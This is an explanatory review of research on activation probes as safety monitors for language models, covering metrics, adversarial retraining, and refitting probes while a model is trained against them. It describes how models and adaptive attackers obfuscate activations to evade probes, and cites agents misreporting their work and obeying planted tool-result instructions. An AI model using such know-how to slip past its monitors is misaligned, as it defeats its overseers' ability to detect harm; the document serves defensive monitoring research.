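# Defending activation probes against obfuscation: adversarial training, ensembles and multi-layer monitors

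## Probes, obfuscation and how a monitor is scored

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes between receiving text and producing it. A text filter uses only the text itself. Developers train probes to flag harmful requests, deception and other properties that matter for safety. Running a probe adds little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

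A model's activations can change while its behaviour stays the same. A probe that worked last month may then miss the behaviour it was built to detect. Researchers call this obfuscation.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (a small neural network) transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. In the notation of *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), slightly simplified, the vector r for one token changes from layer ℓ to the next like this:

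r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that the running sum is called the "residual stream" because each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. This view goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Information that an early layer adds to the stream can remain there for later layers to use, and a probe can pick it up at any point along the way. From here on, "activation" means the vector at one layer for one token.

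### The linear probe

The simplest probe gives an activation h the score

z(h) = w·h + b

The probe multiplies each number in h by its own weight in w, sums the products and adds a constant b to get the score z(h). The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far h lies along it. The points where z(h) = 0 form a flat boundary with "harmful" on one side and "benign" on the other. Nonlinear probes transform h first, so their boundary is curved.

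The weights come from labelled examples. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses a model's activations at one layer on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from a public dataset. Training adjusts w and b until harmful tokens score above zero and benign tokens score below it, with some margin. Every token inherits the label of the whole answer, so even the word "the" in a bomb recipe counts as harmful. This is crude but seems to work well enough. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) instead averages the activations over each response, and fits its probes on 500 responses.

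A "monitor" here is any detector that runs on activations, whether it uses one probe or several combined. It raises an alarm only when its score is above a threshold that the operator picks. Zero is the natural boundary during fitting, but it is rarely the right threshold in use, because the choice depends on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate.

### What counts as obfuscation

Obfuscation is a change in activations that lowers a monitor's score while the monitored behaviour persists. If the score falls because the model has stopped giving harmful answers, the defender has what they wanted. Showing obfuscation therefore requires measuring behaviour separately from the score.

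*Alignment via Training Against Probes* reports experiments that trained models to lower the score of a frozen probe, one whose weights stay fixed throughout. The training loss from the probe went to zero, but the models' StrongREJECT score, a judge's rating of how much an answer helps with a harmful request, stayed above 0.40. The activations for harmful and benign answers had both shifted the same way along w until the average harmful answer crossed the probe's fixed boundary, but the two groups remained about as distinct as before.

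So a probe's score can fall for two reasons. The information may still be in the activations, but in a place or direction the old probe doesn't cover, and updating the probe can fix this. Or the model may have stopped encoding the distinction at all, which is much worse because no activation monitor can detect a distinction that isn't in the activations.

To tell them apart, the defender fits a fresh probe to the finished model's activations on labelled examples, then tests it on examples held back from the fitting. If the fresh probe does well, the information survived. It did in the frozen-probe experiments, where fresh linear probes reached an AUROC (a measure of ranking, defined below, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) of 0.88 on one model and 0.90 on the other, against 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

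If a fresh linear probe fails, that shows only that no linear boundary separates the classes at the layers tested, and a nonlinear probe might still succeed. The successful results above come from a fixed set of answers that the trained model did not write. They show that its activations still differ between harmful and benign text it is given, but they are weaker evidence about text it generates.

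Wehner and Fritz fitted fresh probes on the trained model's own responses, and one of their runs looks like partial loss. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, to be less toxic by showing it pairs of its own answers, with a text classifier choosing the better one. Fresh probes then reached an AUROC of 0.770, compared with 0.926 when a probe chose the better answer instead. Oddly, the fresh probes did worse when no probe had been used in training. Wehner and Fritz ran a single seed and call their results noisy, so this is weak evidence.

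The definition also doesn't require an adversary. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes on two open models and then applied routine updates to the models that were unrelated to the probes. Reducing the precision of the weights did little harm. Light fine-tuning lowered the probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases. In the cases Duan checked, retraining the probe recovered a median 98% of the loss, which suggests that the signal had drifted rather than been erased. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for fine-tuning meant to teach refusals. A drop in a probe's performance after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that training has pushed the model towards evasion.

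### Recall, AUROC and the threshold

Papers in this literature often report two metrics, AUROC and recall at 1% false positives. AUROC is the probability that a random bad case scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half. It depends only on how the monitor ranks cases, so it doesn't require a threshold. Recall at 1% false positives is the share of bad cases the monitor catches when its threshold is set to flag at most 1% of benign ones.

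Suppose a service receives 10,000 benign requests and 50 harmful ones, and its monitor has 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The monitor catches 45 harmful requests and flags 100 benign ones, so its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is about 31%. This is a strong monitor by the standards of the field, but its precision is low because harmful requests are rare. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% with the same recall, it would flag only 10 benign requests, and precision would rise to about 82%. Production systems aim for roughly this lower rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic set the thresholds of several classifiers to flag 0.1% of a public set of chatbot conversations. Their final system, which includes a linear probe, flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

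A monitor can have an excellent AUROC and still catch no harmful requests at a threshold that flags only 1% of benign ones. Suppose 2% of benign requests score above every harmful request, and the other 98% score below every harmful request. The AUROC is 0.98, but the threshold has to sit within that top 2%, above all the harmful requests, so recall is zero. AUROC averages over all pairs of one harmful and one benign request, so the few benign requests that determine the threshold barely affect it.

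Real probes come close to this. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested probes on AI agents that misreport their own work to users. A probe with an AUROC of 0.979 had 18.9% recall at 1% false positives and 56.8% at 2%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, monitored an agent for signs that it would obey malicious instructions planted in its tool results. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 bad cases at a threshold set in advance for 5% false alarms. Gao labels the test under-supported because it had fewer than the 40 bad cases required beforehand, but zero out of 38 is still hard to explain away. The best probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) caught 43% at 1% false positives, while the best language-model classifier in the comparison caught 55%. Neither would be adequate as the only safeguard if every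 alarm blocked a user. If an alarm only sends the conversation for closer review, the operator can tolerate a higher false-positive rate, and weak recall at 1% matters less.

A probe can also have a high AUROC and no recall if obfuscation lowers every score by the same amount. The ranking of the scores does not change, so neither does the AUROC, but a threshold chosen before the shift catches far fewer cases, perhaps none. The frozen-probe result above is roughly of this kind. Recomputing recall at 1% false positives with a new threshold, taken from the shifted benign scores, would also hide the failure. A recall figure for a changed model therefore means little unless one knows whether the threshold stayed the same.

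Low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. Gao gives the minimum number of independent benign cases needed to certify a threshold as log δ / log(1 − α), where α is the permitted false-alarm rate and δ is the permitted chance of being wrong about it. With both at 5%, the minimum is 59; with α at 1% and δ still at 5%, it is 299. Duan reports that harmfulness probes lost a median 0.024 of AUROC after updates but 0.10 of recall at 1% false positives, which fits the argument that the damage shows up at the threshold first. However, Duan's test sets held about 150 benign examples at most, so each of those thresholds depended on one or two benign scores. The direction of the recall result is believable, but its size is less so.

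A monitor may check an agent many times during a long task, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Gao calculates that with a 5% false-alarm rate per check, ten independent checks give a harmless task a 40% chance of setting off at least one alarm. At 1% per check, the chance is still nearly 10%.

### Where the pressure comes from

Obfuscation is a harder problem than ordinary drift when something searches for low scores, since drift isn't directed at lowering them. The defender's options depend a lot on who runs the search.

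An outsider can also try to evade a probe with crafted inputs. The model and the probe stay fixed while the attacker searches for a prompt that draws out the harmful answer without triggering the probe. The attacker controls the optimiser, decides how long to run it, and can tailor the attack to the defence, which makes it an adaptive attack. The defender cannot stop this search and may never learn that it took place. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that such attacks could cut a harmfulness probe's recall from 100% to 0% while 90% of jailbreak attempts succeeded. Kramár and colleagues concede that their improvements do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

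Pressure can also come from the developer's own training run. Here the probe's score is part of the loss, and gradients (the signals that tell the optimiser how to change each weight) pass through the probe into the model. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes* the objective has the form

loss = probe loss + β · KL(p_base ‖ p_θ)

The second term is a KL penalty, which grows as the next-token probabilities of the model in training, p_θ, diverge from those of the original model, p_base. A larger β keeps the model's outputs closer to the original's. The experiments set β to 16 for one harmfulness model and 4 for the other, and computed the penalty only on benign exchanges. The penalty does not by itself rule out obfuscation, because it constrains only outputs, and two models can produce nearly the same outputs from different activations. The developer has complete control of the optimiser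 and can stop it, change β or refit the probe during training. But the optimiser can change the model's weights, which no prompt can do, and the gradient gives the exact change in the activations that would lower the score.

In reinforcement learning with the detector in the reward, the developer again runs the optimiser, but the optimiser gets much less information. The detector scores each answer the model writes, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. No gradient passes through the detector, so an evasive strategy has to appear in the model's samples before training can reinforce it. The developer sets the reward and the KL penalty. Wehner and Fritz used a closely related form of preference training, in which their probe scored five candidate answers to each prompt and the lowest-scoring one became the example to imitate.

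A defender can intervene in four ways. They can retrain the probe or give it a different form. They can base each decision on several probes at different layers. They can keep some probes away from any optimiser that might learn to evade them. They can also train the model so that harmful behaviour stays readable in its activations even under attack.

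## Retraining a probe on the inputs that fooled it

When a probe misses a harmful case, the most direct fix is to add that case to its training data and retrain the probe, leaving the language model unchanged. Researchers call this adversarial training when someone searches for the misses on purpose.

The idea is older than probes on chatbots. Work on detecting images altered to fool a classifier goes back at least to *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* by Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017). In *Probing for Artifacts*, Rounds, Kingsland and colleagues (2020) built a detector that read all of an image classifier's activations together, and trained it on the output of several attack algorithms to make it more robust. An opponent can still look for an attack that the detector wasn't trained on.

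### The objective, and one round of retraining

The defender wants a probe that does well on the worst case an opponent can find. As a formula, they look for the probe weights θ that solve

min_θ { E_benign[ L(D_θ(h(x)), 0) ] + E_harmful[ max_{a ∈ A(x)} L(D_θ(h(x, a)), 1) ] }

Here h(x) is the model's activation on input x, D_θ is the probe, and L is a loss that grows as the probe's output moves away from the right label (0 for benign, 1 for harmful). The opponent may make any change a in A(x), the set of changes after which the model still does the harmful thing. The minimum is over the probe's weights only, because the model's are fixed.

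*Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) uses a similar objective to train detectors of AI-generated images. Its A(x) is a small box around each image, since no pixel may change by more than a set amount. The defender of a probe has no such limit. Any wording that still gets the harmful answer out of the model belongs to A(x), so nobody can list the set or compute the maximum loss over it exactly. A search may find a bad case but miss the worst one, so the loss the defender measures can underestimate the worst-case loss.

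The minimisation can also fail. *Fragile Reconstruction* reports that adversarial training made DIRE, a detector that judges images by how well a diffusion model reconstructs them, worse on ordinary images without giving it any meaningful resistance to attack. A defender who retrains a probe should check that it still works on ordinary harmful cases before treating any other result as a success.

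In practice the defender replaces the maximum with a growing collection of misses. Each round starts with cases where the model did the harmful thing but the probe's score stayed below the threshold. Someone has to confirm the harm, because a low score on a harmless answer is correct. The defender records the activations, labels them harmful and adds them to a pool that holds the original training data and the misses from every earlier round. They refit the probe on the whole pool, then choose a new threshold so that at most 1% of held-out benign examples score above it.

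That last step is easy to skip. Suppose the refit raises every score by one point. At the old threshold, the probe now catches more harmful cases, which looks like progress, but it also flags more benign ones and is no better at telling the two apart. Setting the threshold from fresh benign scores removes the apparent gain. Recalibrating can hide a failure when the model has changed, but that concern doesn't apply here because only the probe has changed.

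### Why earlier misses stay in the pool

Suppose benign activations cluster around zero along some direction, the misses from round one sit at +3, and the misses from round two sit at −3. After round one, a linear probe puts its boundary at about +1.5 and flags everything above it. If the defender then refits using only the misses from round two, the boundary moves to −1.5 and the probe flags everything below it, so the original attack works again. An opponent could alternate between just these two attacks forever.

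Keeping both groups in the pool prevents this, but now the linear probe has a different problem. Its score is linear, so the score halfway between two activations is the average of their scores:

z((h₁ + h₂)/2) = (z(h₁) + z(h₂))/2

A linear probe cannot flag activations at +3 and −3 without also flagging the benign cases at zero, because its score at the midpoint is the average of its scores at the two ends. With thousands of dimensions, training can often find another direction that separates both groups of misses from the benign cases. But the averaging rule holds in any number of dimensions, so once the misses surround the benign cluster, a linear probe cannot catch them all without also flagging benign cases.

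The probe therefore needs enough capacity to draw a flexible boundary. Bailey and colleagues tried an MLP probe with a hidden layer of 64 units, which can draw a curved boundary, and an ensemble of linear probes that grew by one each round. To add a probe to the ensemble, the defender subtracted the average benign activation from the average activation of the newest misses and used the result as a new direction. The ensemble's score for an activation was its highest cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) to any of its directions. The defender never discards a direction, so old attacks stay covered.

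Each direction added to the ensemble can raise the score of a benign case but never lower it, so the threshold has to rise to keep the false-positive rate at 1%, and some harmful cases may then fall below it. If 70 probes each had their own threshold at 1% false positives and made independent mistakes, together they would flag about half of all benign traffic. To hold the total at 1%, each probe could flag only about 0.014%. Real probes make overlapping mistakes, so together they would flag less benign traffic than this example suggests, but still more than a single probe would.

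Bailey and colleagues released the main test of this method in December 2024. The refitted probes caught every earlier attack but still missed new ones after more than 70 rounds. The researchers saw no clear sign of improvement, but they could not rule out that the process would eventually converge in the defender's favour.

At least for the MLP probe, the failure seems to come from activations missing from its training data rather than from a lack of capacity. The probe gave consistently high scores to all the earlier attacks at once.

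It is less clear how far the result carries over to a deployed monitor. The opponent had complete access to the model, which users of a hosted service don't have, but the defender immediately received every successful attack with the correct label, which no real defender does. The test also covered only probes that read the last token of the prompt, on a single model with 8 billion parameters. In the abstract of the version published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Bailey and colleagues call their overall results "nuanced" and say that some probe architectures are more robust than others.

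### Variation that does not adapt

Probes do much better against attacks that don't target them. Bailey and colleagues also tested their probes, which had never trained on a jailbreak, on seven families of ordinary jailbreaks that people had designed to get past a model's refusals. A linear probe that read the model's answer caught 95% of them on average at a 1% false positive rate. One that read only the end of the prompt caught 84%, with a range from 59% to 100% across the families. These jailbreaks changed the inputs a great deal, but nobody had chosen the changes for their effect on the probe's score.

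More varied training data can help when ordinary variation breaks a probe. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied this with Google's open Gemma 3 models. Kumar had each model answer 1,000 factual questions under two system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation), one asking for honest answers and one for deliberately false ones. Linear probes on the last token of the answer separated the honest answers from the false ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every model size. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as pirate talk or sarcasm, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers per style. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model (4B) and to 0.485, roughly chance, for the 27-billion-parameter model (27B).

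To repair the probe, Kumar added answers in four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) to its training data, then measured the new probe's AUROC on the other four.

| Unseen style | 4B, plain training | 4B, with four styles added | 27B, plain training | 27B, with four styles added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.881 | 0.993 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
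| Slang | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.804 | 0.937 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Mean | 0.916 | 0.979 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

The probe generalised to styles it had not trained on. Nearly all of the gain comes from the Shakespearean and sarcastic answers, because the plain probe already handled the other two styles.

Kumar describes the 27B model's improvement as a recovery from 0.485 to 0.983, but the 0.485 is for a probe at layer 27. The augmentation test used layer 34, where the plain probe already averaged about 0.92 over all eight styles. Most of the apparent recovery therefore seems to have come from something other than the added styles. The change of layer is the obvious candidate, but it may not be the only cause, since the 4B model shows a similar gap between the two tests (0.76 against 0.91) that Kumar doesn't explain. The gain of about 0.06 over the plain probe at layer 34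 is a more reliable measure of the improvement.

What these probes detect is also uncertain. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had answered correctly despite being instructed to lie, and the probe performed about as well on these as on the genuine lies. Kumar takes this as a sign that the probe may be recognising the instruction to lie rather than deception. Such a probe could still help detect when a model has been given bad instructions, but it might miss a model that lies without being told to.

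None of this is evidence about an adaptive opponent, because Kumar fixed the eight styles without reference to any probe's score, and the test measures the probe's average performance on styles it hasn't seen. The objective above uses a maximum instead of an average, and the difference matters even in this small experiment. An opponent who could only choose among the four unseen styles would choose sarcasm every time, so the relevant AUROC for the 27B model would be 0.932, not 0.983. A real opponent has many more options and can keep looking until one works.

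Style augmentation still seems worth doing, because users often write in unusual styles without trying to evade anything, and a probe that fails on sarcasm will misclassify some of these ordinary inputs. But the augmentation shouldn't count towards a claim of adversarial robustness.

### The defender needs cases the probe has missed

Every round of retraining depends on confirmed misses. In *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) refitted probes to a model that had learned to evade detection. Refitting on the model's clean activations raised recall at 1% false positives from 0.040 to 0.146, while refitting on confirmed evasion cases raised it to 0.986.

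"Clean" here means activations from the same model when it was not evading. Refitting on these gives a small gain of 0.146, which might be close to zero because the margin of error is 0.134. More worryingly, the refitted probes did about as well as the originals on cases without evasion (0.996 against 0.998), so a defender who tested only on such cases would conclude that the monitor worked very well.

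The 0.986 figure shows that the information was still in the activations and that an ordinary refit could recover it. But the refit requires the defender to have already caught the kind of cases that the probe is meant to find. Lyons Keenan and colleagues even say that a defender who had such cases would not need a monitor.

Retraining a probe on confirmed cases of evasion can still be useful, because a probe takes little compute and other ways of confirming a case may take a lot of work. For example, investigators might establish 50 cases by hand and train a probe on them that finds the next 5,000. There is some evidence that a small number of examples is enough. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) found that replacing 5% of a probe's training data with outputs from a model that had learned to evade improved recall, and that replacing more brought no further gain. Retraining only helps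 if the confirmed cases resemble the undetected ones.

Operators can look for inputs that fooled the probe in live traffic, but what they find depends on which conversations they review. Developers of malware detectors face the same problem. In one common arrangement, analysts label the files that the detector finds hardest to classify, and the next version trains on those labels. *More Is Never Less* (2026) evaluates detectors that retrain monthly in this way, and it includes an attacker whose files both pass as benign and avoid being selected for labelling. The defender can then retrain every month without ever learning from a successful attack. A monitor for a language model would have the same weakness if its operators reviewed only conversations with scores near the threshold.

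Reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations avoids this, because an opponent can't control which conversations are drawn. But misses are rare. In the earlier example of a service with 10,000 benign requests and 50 harmful ones, the monitor leaves 9,905 requests unflagged, and 5 of them are harmful. Reviewers would have to read almost 2,000 conversations, on average, to find each miss. If an attack cut recall to zero, there would be 50 misses among 9,950 unflagged requests, or one in 199. Random review is therefore much better for detecting that a monitor's recall has collapsed than for finding the few cases a good monitor misses.

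The defender can also find the probe's misses before anyone else does. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) describes a tool in which an off-the-shelf language model writes candidate inputs and the defender keeps those that mislead the probe. The tool needs no extra training or access to gradients, and the defender can confine the search to a particular setting, such as conversations with a medical chatbot. This gives the defender a labelled set of realistic failures, but only those the language model comes up with, and an opponent might choose others.

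How hard it is to label the inputs that fooled a probe depends on what the probe detects. If it detects requests for weapons instructions, a reviewer can label them from the text alone by reading the answer and judging whether it is harmful. Deception is harder to label because a good lie reads like an honest answer, so the reviewer has to know both the truth and what the model took to be true. Developers monitor activations for deception because the text may not reveal it, and for the same reason they will struggle to confirm the examples they need to retrain the probe.

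## Refitting the probe while the model is trained against it

The retraining described so far left the language model unchanged. If a developer puts a probe's score into the model's training loss, the model changes after every step, and so do the activations that the probe reads. Some AI safety writers call this "the most forbidden technique", as Wehner and Fritz note. These writers worry that the model will learn to evade the monitor instead of improving, and that the developer will lose the monitor as well.

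One possible defense against obfuscation is to keep refitting the probe as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests this on harmfulness and dishonesty.

### The training loop

The researchers wanted any improvement to come from the probes, so they started with models that misbehave. For harmfulness, they used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which its developer never trained to refuse. They also used a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals they had removed by "abliteration", which finds and deletes the direction in activation space that the model relies on to refuse. For dishonesty, they used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, unmodified.

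Each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes answers to 16 prompts, of which eight invite the bad behaviour and eight do not.
2. The detector scores every token of those answers, at layer 19 for harmfulness and at each of layers 20 to 35 for dishonesty.
3. The optimiser changes the model to lower the loss, while the detector's weights stay fixed. It changes only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model's own.
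4. The detector trains again on the changed model's activations.

At a single layer, the loss is

loss = (1/|T|) Σ_t Σ_k max(0, 1 + z_k(h_t)) + β · KL(p_base ‖ p_θ)

Here T is the set of answer tokens, h_t is the activation at token t, and z_k is the score from probe k. With a single probe, the inner sum has one term. A token that scores +2 adds 3 to the sum, a token at −0.5 adds 0.5, and a token at −1 or below adds nothing, so lowering its score further does not reduce the sum. The second term is the KL penalty introduced earlier.

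The runs were very short, at 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for dishonesty, so the models wrote only 800 and 480 answers respectively during training.

The refit in part 4 needs no new labels. The researchers run the labelled answers from the original fit through the current model and refit the probe on the new activations, keeping the original labels. Retraining on confirmed misses, by contrast, requires someone to catch the model misbehaving.

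### Three update regimes

The study compares three ways of handling the probe after each model update. A frozen probe keeps its initial weights. A continuously updated probe trains further from its current weights, for 2,000 optimisation steps if it is a single linear probe. In the retrained regime, the researchers fit a new probe from scratch, which takes 5,000 steps.

With frozen probes, the loss went to zero but the models stayed harmful. Continuously updating the probes reduced both harmfulness and dishonesty. Retraining them from scratch gave roughly the same results but took more compute, so refitting the probe at all seems to matter most.

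The loss from a frozen probe can fall to zero without any change in the model's behaviour, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the average harmful answer scores +2, the average benign answer scores −2, and the boundary is at 0. If the model shifts all of its activations by −3 along the probe's direction, the harmful average moves to −1 and the benign average to −5. Both are now on the safe side, and the loss at the harmful average has fallen from 3 to 0. But the two averages are still 4 apart, and the model still writes the same answers.

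If the defender refits the probe at this point, the boundary moves to −3, halfway between the averages. Relative to the new boundary, harmful answers score +2 again and the loss returns to 3, so the shift lowered the loss for only one step.

This suggests why refitting changes behaviour. A shift that affects all activations alike also affects the activations of the labelled answers, so the refit cancels it. If the model starts writing harmless answers instead, their activations will resemble those of the labelled benign answers, and the refit has nothing to cancel. This explanation fits the results, but the study doesn't test it directly.

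### Why a new threshold is not enough

In the example, the defender could have left the probe's weights unchanged and moved the threshold to −3. This stops working if the direction that separates the two classes also changes.

Suppose each activation has two numbers. Before training, the harmful average is (2, 0) and the benign average is (−2, 0), so the probe uses only the first number. After training, the averages are (−3, 2) and (−3, −2). No threshold on the old probe can separate them because their first numbers are now the same. They still differ by 4 in the second number, but the defender needs new probe weights to detect this. If the direction between the averages turns by an angle θ, the old probe measures a fraction cos θ of the gap, which is 87% at 30°, half at 60° and zero at 90°.

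The refitted probes in the study turned by up to about 90° from their starting direction, but the angle between two probes can exaggerate how much the model has changed. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many quite different directions separate the same data about equally well. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten probes to different samples of text from one unchanged model and found an average cosine similarity of 0.25 between them, which corresponds to an angle of about 75°. A continuously updated probe starts from its old weights, so its direction should vary less than that of a probe fitted from scratch, but some of the 90° may still come from this variation rather than from changes in the model.

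Moderate rotation can also be harmless. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared base models with chat and reasoning models made from them, none of which were trained against a probe. The direction between the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt turned by 17° to 35°. Probes fitted to the base models still worked on the new ones, with AUROC changing by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main set of prompts.

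A better test is to run the original probe on the trained model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a follow-up to the experiments above, ran this test. When gradients passed through the probe, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. Because AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples, changing the threshold could not have repaired the old probe. A new linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86.

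The AUROC fell by about the same amount whether the researchers kept the training probe fixed or refitted it. This is a little surprising for the fixed probe, because a pure shift like the one in the example would have left the AUROC at 0.87. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, the average scores of harmful and benign answers both fall during fine-tuning. Perhaps the two groups also come to overlap more along the old probe's direction, which would lower the AUROC.

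The follow-up also shows that the angle alone is a poor guide to whether the original probe still works. In one comparison, the reward came from a frozen copy of the base model, so training could not lower the score by changing the activations that the probe read. The harmfulness direction still turned by about 50° on Mistral, but the original probe kept its AUROC. Training through the probe turned the direction only slightly further, by up to 62°, and the original probe failed.

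Moving the old monitor to another layer doesn't help much either. The loss acted at layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, because the gradient also passes back through the earlier layers. Refitting the probe during training keeps the training signal useful, but it doesn't make other probes fitted to the old model accurate again. An outside auditor who has one of those probes needs to refit it too.

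### What the models learned to do

The study mainly measures harmfulness on 40 requests from ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful prompts. The researchers used a different set to pick each run's best checkpoint, and required that checkpoint to keep at least 95% of the original model's score on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. The table gives the average StrongREJECT score (lower is less harmful) for plain requests and two attacks: GCG, which automatically searches for text to add to the request, and prefilling, which starts the model's answer with a few words of agreement. "Polytope" is a nonlinear polytope detector with 16 probes. For comparison, the table also includes DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

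| Training | Mistral, plain | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, prefill | Llama, plain | Llama, GCG | Llama, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Linear probe, retrained | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Polytope, frozen | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
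| Polytope, updated | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Polytope, retrained | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.76 |

On plain requests, frozen probes lowered the score slightly, while updated and retrained probes removed most of it. This gap is too large to be noise, but differences of about 0.1 between detectors could be. The study reports scores for plain requests again as the starting point for a later experiment, and the two sets differ by up to 0.16 even though they use the same checkpoints and prompts.

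A low StrongREJECT score means only that the answer is useless to someone who wants to do harm, not that the model refused. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses at the selected checkpoints trained with updated probes. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers appeared to comply but had placeholders where the dangerous content should be. A large share of responses, particularly from Mistral, were disrupted text, such as one repeated sentence or a numbered list with no text.

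This follows from the loss, which penalises tokens that look harmful but doesn't specify what a good answer would be. Garbled text satisfies it as well as a polite refusal does. Garbled answers do prevent the harm, but a company probably wouldn't want to ship a model that gives them. The damage seems mostly confined to harmful requests, since refus rates on 250 safe but alarming-sounding prompts stayed at or below 6%. But that test counts only refusals. A model that avoids harmful requests by changing the subject might do the same with safe ones, and the test wouldn't detect it.

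The honesty results don't have this problem. The researchers tested Qwen3-14B on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that asks a model what it believes and then checks whether it contradicts itself under pressure. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a linear probe, 0.70 with a nonlinear polytope and 0.75 with a linear polytope, and the answers stayed coherent. For example, when told to write an article arguing that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and a declassified memo, while the model trained with the nonlinear polytope replied that the fossil evidence was overwhelming.

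These honesty figures are probably somewhat too high, because for each detector the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best MASK score and reported that score on the same 100 prompts. With 100 prompts, each score also has a standard error of about 0.05. The improvement over 0.47 looks real, but the order of the three detectors is much less certain.

### The number of probes, and the alternatives

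It isn't clear that the more elaborate detectors justify their added complexity. A polytope detector flags a token if any of its K probes fires. The researchers tried a nonlinear version on Mistral with K set to 1, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and compared the trade-off between harmfulness and general ability. The six curves overlapped, with only K = 64 doing slightly better, and a single linear probe came close to all of them. On Llama, the polytope did better than the linear probe in the updated regime (0.05 against 0.22 on plain requests) but worse in the retrained regime (0.22 against 0.10). Continuing to refit the detector made a far bigger difference than which detector was used.

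The study also compares probe training with established methods on Mistral, giving each the same number of labelled pairs, from 500 to 5,000. With fewer pairs, probe training reduced harmfulness more than DPO at the same level of general ability, but at 5,000 pairs the two were about equal. So the main advantage of probe training seems to be that it needs less labelled data.

Steering, which changes activations while the model runs without changing the weights, did worse than probe training at every data size. The study tested both adding a fixed direction to the activations and pushing them back into the polytope's accepted region.

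### How well the improvement survives attack

The low GCG scores in the table are weak evidence of robustness, because GCG was a weak test here. The untrained models were less harmful under GCG than under a plain request, with Mistral falling from 0.73 to 0.52 and Llama from 0.76 to 0.34. Those models already complied with plain requests, so GCG had little room to raise their scores, and the text it added may have spoiled their answers. Even the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusals intact, rose only from 0.09 to 0.10. DPO's apparent win on Llama under GCG (0.03, against 0.52 for a plain request) probably also comes from spoiled answers.

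Prefilling is more informative. It raised the score of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.59, so it does defeat conventional safety training. It raised the score of the Llama model trained with an updated polytope only from 0.05 to 0.07.

Abliteration barely changed the models trained with continuously updated detectors. Their scores moved by between −0.03 and +0.07, while the score of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct rose from 0.09 to 0.76. This makes sense, because a model that rarely refuses has little refusal for abliteration to remove. Three of the four models from the retrained regime did get worse, by 0.18 to 0.22, and the study does not explain why the regimes differ.

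The researchers acknowledge that none of these attacks took the probe training into account, and they call the results a promising proof of concept rather than evidence of security. An attack adapted to the probe training might do much better.

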